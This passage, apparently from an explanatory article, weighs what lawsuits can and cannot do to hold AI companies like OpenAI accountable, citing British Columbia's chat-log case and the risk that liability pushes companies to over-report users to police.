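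A court can make a company hand over evidence, which no scorecard or open letter can do. British Columbia obtained the shooter's chat logs only through a lawsuit, after OpenAI refused to share them. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. If the plaintiffs win, a court can award damages and order a company to stop an unlawful practice, such as making false safety claims.

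However, a court cannot set up a licensing system or impose a testing standard on companies nobody has sued. It usually needs a plaintiff with an actual or imminent injury, so a lawsuit based only on a general fear that a future model will be dangerous is unlikely to stop its training. Damages are an especially poor remedy for the catastrophes some campaigners fear, because no company could pay for the harm.

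Lawsuits can also encourage companies to report too many users. If OpenAI had to pay for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, it would have reason to send the police every ambiguous conversation, including those of novelists. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That figure does not show how many credible threats the company missed or how many users it reported wrongly. Caio Machado, the researcher CIVICUS interviewed, wants legislation that sets a clear threshold for reporting, requires a human to review each case, and lets people seek redress if a company wrongly reports them.
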